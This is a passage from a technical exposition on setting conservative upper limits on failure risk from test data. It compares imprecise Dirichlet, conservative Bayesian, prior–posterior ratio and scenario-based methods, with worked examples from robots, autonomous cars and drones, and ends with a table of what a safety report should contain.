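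The choice of $s$ is partly a convention. As $s$ approaches zero, the analyst becomes almost certain that an outcome missing from the data is impossible, and with an infinite $s$ the analyst learns nothing from the data. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) reports that Walley suggests values up to 2. At $s=1$, the upper limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit, whatever the data. Any $s$ of at least 1 therefore gives an upper limit with frequentist coverage for a single risk, provided the number of trials was fixed in advance.

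To plan with the model, the analyst can add the $s$ imaginary transitions to the successor with the lowest current value and then take the posterior quantile, as the VaR operator does. This choice is the worst case because moving prior weight to a lower-valued successor can only lower the expected value. The updates still converge if the analyst reselects the lowest-valued successor at each update.

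With $s=2$, reaching a limit of 0.057 takes 81 clean trials instead of 50. The model also uses no knowledge beyond the recorded trials. It suits an analyst who has little prior knowledge, or whose knowledge a reviewer wouldn't accept, especially when an action has many possible successors.

### Fixing only a few facts about the prior

An engineer may have good evidence for one statement about the risk but not for a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Littlewood, Zhao and others developed for software reliability, requires only such statements and uses the worst prior consistent with them.

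Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a confidence $w$ that the risk is at most an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. After a clean record, the worst prior for a limit $u$ has only two points. It puts probability $w$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, where the good systems are hardest to tell from bad ones, and the rest just above $u$. Setting the posterior probability of exceeding $u$ equal to $\delta$ gives

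$$u=1-(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{1/n}.$$

With 50 clean trials, $\delta=0.05$ and a goal of 0.01, the limit is 0.025 for an engineer who was 90% confident of meeting the goal, 0.067 for one who was 50% confident, and 0.107 for one who was 10% confident. More clean trials bring the limit closer to 0.01 but never below it, because the engineer has stated no belief about smaller risks.

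Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. To claim with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatalities per mile than human drivers, a standard frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Someone who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

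They also consider evidence from an earlier version. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the new one is certainly no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If that is only 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million. A developer who adds an old machine's trials to the new machine's record is therefore assuming, with near certainty, that the new one is no worse.

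Suppose the engineer with 90% confidence in the goal is also certain that the risk is at least 0.001. One unsafe outcome in 50 raises the limit from 0.025 to 0.105, above the 0.090 that a uniform prior gives for the same record. The worst prior now puts the good systems at 0.001, where an unsafe outcome is least likely. Without that lower bound, they could all be at zero, and the analyst could claim no limit below 1.

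These priors are easy to misuse because the worst prior for one quantity may not be the worst for another. With 50% confidence in the goal, the worst prior for the 95% limit gives a posterior mean risk of 0.013, but another prior that fits the same belief gives 0.015. Zhao and colleagues warn that such errors always make the system look safer than the stated beliefs justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference protects against unjustified detail in the prior, but not against a wrong belief about the goal. If the true risk is just above 0.025, the 90% engineer's limit fails in 29% of datasets. The extra calculation is worthwhile when people can defend the stated confidence, for instance from the record of similar systems that passed the same inspections. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) turns partial prior knowledge into intervals for a Markov model's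 parameters. A planner can then use these intervals much like those of an interval MDP.

### Keeping coverage under any prior

The prior–posterior ratio set goes further and keeps frequentist coverage even if the prior is badly wrong. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, compare the prior density $\pi_0$ of each parameter value with its posterior density $\pi_n$ after $n$ trials, and keep the values for which

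$$\frac{\pi_0(\theta)}{\pi_n(\theta)}<\frac1\delta .$$

At a 95% level, this set excludes a value only if the data have lowered its density by a factor of 20 or more. At the true $\theta$, the ratio of prior to posterior density behaves like the gambler's money at fair odds. It starts at 1 and reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however often anyone checks. The set therefore contains the true value at all times with probability at least 95%, for any prior that gives positive density to every possible value and doesn't depend on the data.

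For a clean record, Bayes' rule reduces the condition to $(1-\theta)^n>\delta\,m(0)$, where $m(0)$ is again the probability that the prior gave to a clean record. The limit is

$$u=1-\big(\delta\,m(0)\big)^{1/n}.$$

With 50 trials, a uniform prior gives $m(0) = 1/51$ and a limit of 0.129. The developer's confident prior, Beta(1, 999), gives $m(0) = 0.952$ and a limit of 0.059, which is less than half as large. Since $m(0)$ can't exceed 1, no prior brings the limit below 0.058, the exact frequentist limit for a single test. The developer's confidence therefore can't bring the limit close to the credible limit of 0.003.

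A wrong prior widens this set instead of making it fail. The table compares the clean record with one that has five unsafe outcomes in 50.

| 95% upper limit | 0 unsafe in 50 | 5 unsafe in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.057 | 0.195 |
| Credible, Beta(1, 999) | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s=2$ | 0.090 | 0.219 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% confidence in 0.01, risk at least 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.51 |
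| Prior–posterior ratio, uniform prior | 0.129 | 0.288 |
| Prior–posterior ratio, Beta(1, 999) | 0.059 | 0.479 |

With five unsafe outcomes, the credible limit under Beta(1, 999) is a tenth of the observed frequency. The ratio set with the same prior gives a limit of 0.479, which is valid but almost useless. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call the prior a "working" prior because nobody has to believe it for the coverage to hold. They suggest a uniform prior when there is no real information about the truth.

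The main drawback is the need for extra trials. With a uniform working prior, a limit of 0.057 takes 135 clean trials instead of 50. The extra trials are reasonable when the regulator distrusts the developer's prior or the developer decides when to stop testing. If everyone agrees on the prior and it comes from real records, the ratio set discards most of the information those records provide, so the analyst should count the earlier trials as data.

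The same construction works for more than two outcomes, and *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) derives a version with a Dirichlet-multinomial prior for sampling from a finite population. For an MDP, the analyst can build one set for each state-action pair and give each set a share of $\delta$. The agent can base its actions on earlier outcomes without invalidating the sets, because each ratio depends only on the next states observed after the action.

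### Giving the data less weight

All three protections assume that the trials are independent draws with a constant risk. If this is doubtful, the analyst can raise the likelihood to a power $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. For a Dirichlet prior, this multiplies every observed count by $\zeta$. With $\zeta=0.5$ and a uniform prior, 50 clean trials count as 25, and the limit rises from 0.057 to 0.109.

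The right discount is sometimes known. For example, if the trials came in batches of five that always share the same outcome, 50 trials contain only as much information as ten, so $\zeta$ should be 0.2 and the limit 0.238. Usually the degree of dependence is unknown, and $\zeta$ is then a judgement that no coverage theorem supports. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models the correlation directly and uses a conservative prior for it as well. Salako and Muhammad report from such work that even small departures from independence can greatly affect the claim.

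If the risk drifts, it is better to discount old trials more than recent ones. If each trial counts for 0.2% less than the one after it, the whole record never counts for more than 500 trials. For the machine whose risk rises to 0.04 over 5,000 trials, this discounting raises the 95% limit on a typical record from 0.024, which is well below the current risk, to 0.053. The drawback is that the limit stops improving after a few thousand trials, even if the machine doesn't wear.

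Discounting makes a wrong prior more harmful because it reduces the weight of the only evidence that could correct it. Under Beta(1, 999), halving the weight of 50 clean trials leaves the limit at 0.003. Discounting also doesn't correct for a missing variable such as the weather. The estimate for the slipping robot would still settle at 5% per step, only more slowly. Discounting is therefore most useful for handling known dependence or gradual change when the prior is weak.

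### Replacing the prior with sampled environments

If a system will run in many places, engineers can use the scenario approach, which samples environments instead of assuming a prior over them. In its simplest form, they fix a policy, test it in $N$ environments drawn independently from those where it will operate, and report its worst performance. If the policy did worse than that in more than a share $\eta$ of all environments, the probability of drawing none of them would be below $(1-\eta)^N$. With 50 test environments, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the policy does worse than reported in at most 5.8% of all environments ($\eta = 0.058$).

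This is the exact frequentist limit for 50 clean trials, but it applies to a different quantity. Fifty trials on one floor give an upper limit on the risk on that floor, while 50 floors on which the policy meets its requirement give an upper limit on the share of floors where it doesn't.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on random parameters. The method requires complete knowledge of every sampled environment, and it guarantees that a good policy exists for a new environment but does not provide a single policy for all environments. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker removed both restrictions in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024). They learn a policy on one group of environments and test it on another. In each test environment,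 they use recorded runs to build an interval MDP and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance that holds with probability 99.99%.

With 300 test environments and 99% confidence, performance falls below the lowest of these bounds in at most 2.7% of all environments. The figure would be 1.5% if the engineers knew each environment exactly, but it is higher because a few of the 300 bounds could be wrong. In a drone problem, the guaranteed probability of completing the task was 0.7100, and the true lowest probability among the test environments was 0.7110. Engineers can claim a higher performance by ignoring the five lowest bounds, but this raises the 2.7% to 5.2%.

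Such tight results took up to a million simulated runs in each environment, which few physical systems could provide. The environments must also be a fair sample of those where the system will operate. Even in a fair sample of 300 sites, a condition that affects 1% of sites has a 5% chance of being absent. The approach is attractive for a fleet or a product used at many sites, but a single plant has no population to sample and still needs a prior or direct testing.

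### What a report of the guarantee should state

A reviewer can make these checks only if the developer supplies the details, including how people decided that a trial was clean. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can allow a car's planned action or intervene. A log that records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the analyst tries to use it conservatively. Interventions are also difficult to judge, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

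The table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries for a developer who uses the Beta(1, 999) prior.

| Item | Entry for the 50 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Requirement, with its period and allowed error | Risk at most 0.01 per use, with posterior probability 95% |
| Policy and conditions covered | One action, current software, dry floor |
| Prior in imaginary trials, and its source | Uniform plus 998 clean trials, from an engineer's judgement |
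| Transitions ruled out in advance | None |
| Data and stopping rule | 50 trials, none unsafe, number fixed beforehand |
| How people classified the outcomes | Two observers reviewed video of every trial |
| Division of $\delta$ and number of posterior samples | One pair, exact calculation |
| Claimed limit | 0.003 |
| Conflict between prior and data | None, but a clean record cannot reveal an optimistic prior |
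| Limits under other priors | 0.057 (uniform), 0.090 (imprecise Dirichlet, $s=2$) |
| Coverage at a fixed unfavourable model | Below 0.1% at a true risk of 0.01 |
| Limit valid under any prior and stopping rule | 0.059 |
| Dependence and drift | Independent trials and constant risk assumed, no discount |

Only the claimed limit meets the requirement, so the regulator can see that acceptance would rest on the 998 trials that nobody ran.
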